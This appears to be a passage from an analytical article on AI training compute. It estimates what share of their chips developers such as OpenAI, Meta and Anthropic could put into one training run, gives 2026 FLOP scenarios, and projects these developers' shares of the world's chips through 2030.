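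However, most research computing doesn't go into a model's final training. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to uses other than inference and training runs, mainly experiments.

A single training run can use a small share of a developer's chips. In late 2024, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s to train advanced models, and its lab probably had about 248,000 H100e in total. The largest run Meta disclosed the following year, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s, or about 13% of that total.

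No disclosure so far resembles the 2024 projection's assumption that a developer would use 80% of its chips for training. Even Anthropic's 66% covers all of its research. A developer could still use 80% for training for a few months if it thought one very large model was worth the lost revenue and delayed experiments.

### The product with 2026 figures

OpenAI is used as the example here because its capacity is the best known. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI will have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If all the new capacity is Blackwell, at about 1,200 H100e per megawatt, the total would be 5.5 million to 6.7 million H100e.

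The $50 billion that OpenAI plans to spend on computing in 2026 gives a slightly lower estimate. If spending triples each year at a steady rate, it will reach an annual rate of about $82 billion by December, enough to rent 4.7 million to 5.9 million H100e at $1.60 to $2 an hour each. A share of 15% of the 38 million running chips, or 5.7 million H100e, is consistent with both estimates. That share is also at the low end of the 15 to 20% that Dean forecast for the largest two or three developers.

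For a run of 90 days at 40% of peak speed, which was the 2024 assumption, each H100e does about 6.2e21 FLOP. The answer then depends on how many of its chips OpenAI uses:

| Share of OpenAI's chips on the run | H100e | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 13%, as for Behemoth | 0.74 million | 5e27 |
| 50%, all research and training | 2.9 million | 1.8e28 |
| 80%, as assumed in 2024 | 4.6 million | 2.8e28 |

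A run twice as long would double every figure in the last column. The two larger runs would have to spread across several sites, because Colossus 2 had only about 1.1 million H100e in mid-2026.

The smallest of these runs is about ten times larger than any publicly known run. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP, as the largest known. Training it would take about 81,000 H100e for 90 days, or twice as many if the chips used 16-bit numbers. Colossus 1 alone had about 276,000 H100e. Most leading developers have stopped publishing such figures, so there have probably been larger runs.

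Half of OpenAI's chips would be about 6% of the 45 million H100e sold by the end of 2026. The 2024 projection assumed 26% for 2030, from a range of 10 to 40%. It assumed that one company would own a third of the world's chips. Google comes closest to that share, but DeepMind gets less than half of what Google has running.

### Can one developer's share keep growing?

A developer's share could still reach the 2024 level if the developer's computing power grows faster than the industry's. Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in May 2026 that a developer can't outgrow the industry for long. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's computing power and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and pass 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry. Keeping up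 fourfold growth would then require investment in AI to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which You thinks would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

He doesn't expect progress to stop then, since a flat budget still adds chips every year and the chips keep improving. He also warns that the rest of the world's chips aren't freely available. Long-term contracts cover many of them, and Meta and Google use some for recommendation systems, which are very profitable.

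More recent figures change the timing. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, less than the threefold growth in You's example. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in spending on computing at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. If each dollar keeps buying the same amount of computing power, their shares of the world's running chips develop like this:

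| End of year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 11% | 7% | 18% |
| 2026 | 13% | 11% | 24% |
| 2028 | 17% | 27% | 44% |
| 2030 | 22% | 64% | 86% |

The last row can't happen unless other developers use a smaller share of the chips. DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI already used about 20% of the running chips in 2025, which leaves at most 80% for the other two. Nearly all of the increase also comes from Anthropic, whose spending would have to rise from about $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026 to $2.6 trillion three years later.

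Anthropic's contracts cover only the start of that growth. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. At fourfold growth, Anthropic's spending would reach that level by spring 2027. More than a third of the amount is for SpaceXAI's chips, which Anthropic can give up on 90 days' notice from early next year.

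OpenAI has signed for more capacity but expects slower growth. It forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 by the end of the year, its capacity will have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2025, down from threefold before. Air Street Press counts 26 gigawatts of contracts in all, about 7% of the 370 gigawatts that Europe 2031 projects for the world. A third of that world total would be more than 120 gigawatts.

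A developer can also enlarge its biggest training run without a larger share of the world's chips, by shifting chips to it from experiments and from serving users. Raising the run's share of the developer's chips from 13%, as for Behemoth, to half would make the run almost four times larger, but a developer can make that shift only once.

If one developer could still use 6% of the stock for a training run at the end of 2030, it would have about 31 million H100e from a stock of 520 million, or 90 million from a stock of 1.5 billion. With the 26% share assumed in 2024, it would have 135 million to 390 million.
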